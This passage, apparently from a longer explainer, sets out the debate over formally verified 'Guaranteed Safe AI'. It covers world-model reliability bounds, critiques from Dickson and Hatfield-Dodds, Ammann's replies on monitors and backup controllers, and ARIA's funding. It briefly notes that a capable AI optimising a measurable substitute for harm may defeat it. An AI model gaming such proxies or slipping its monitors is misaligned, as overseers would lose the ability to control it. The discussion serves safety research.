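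The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for 1,000. They therefore recommend checking during operation whether events match the model's predictions and switching to a trusted backup system if they don't.

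### Whether anyone can write the specification

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this proved only that the program lacked certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's account, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software makes up only about 20% of the risk. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. Predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading project in 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

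Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof. In the virus example, Ammann suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, and rejecting the virus if one might. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. A monotone detector makes the same trade, accepting more false alarms in return for a proof.

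Ammann also thinks guarantees over a short period can be enough if a simple backup controller takes over whenever the advanced AI is about to leave the range of situations from which the backup can recover. The verifier then has to look only a few steps ahead. This works for a power grid with a known safe state, but less well for an agent that takes irreversible actions, such as sending emails.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality, and would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where outsiders can examine them.

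Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of the difficulty of specifying harm. The term is vague, and whether advice is harmful may depend on countless facts about the person who receives it. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

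Some critics argue from computability theory that nobody can prove a superintelligent AI safe, because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replies that proofs about particular programs are still possible. For example, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable. Steve Omohundro, who developed a related proposal with Max Tegmark, makes a similar point in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that designers should build systems whose safety they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever they have built.

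Both sides accept that formal methods work for well-defined software, and neither expects a proof that a chatbot is harmless. They disagree about how much of the danger from powerful AI lies in areas that people can model. Ammann believes that securing critical infrastructure would remove a large part of that danger, and expects AI to help write the models and specifications. AI systems have become very good at producing computer-checked proofs, which helps with the verifier, but Dickson objects that the hardest work comes earlier, in deciding what to prove. Dickson's argument seems stronger for a monitor of general-purpose agents, because the operator can't list in advance every harm that such an agent might cause.

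The main public funder of this research is the British research agency ARIA. Through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, ARIA had planned to fund a general-purpose method for building AI systems with safety guarantees, but its *Safeguarded AI* page lists that part as cancelled. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership described a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, covering software, hardware and multi-agent systems. The cancellation was a funding decision and doesn't show that the original goal was impossible. ARIA now expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers already write exact specifications.
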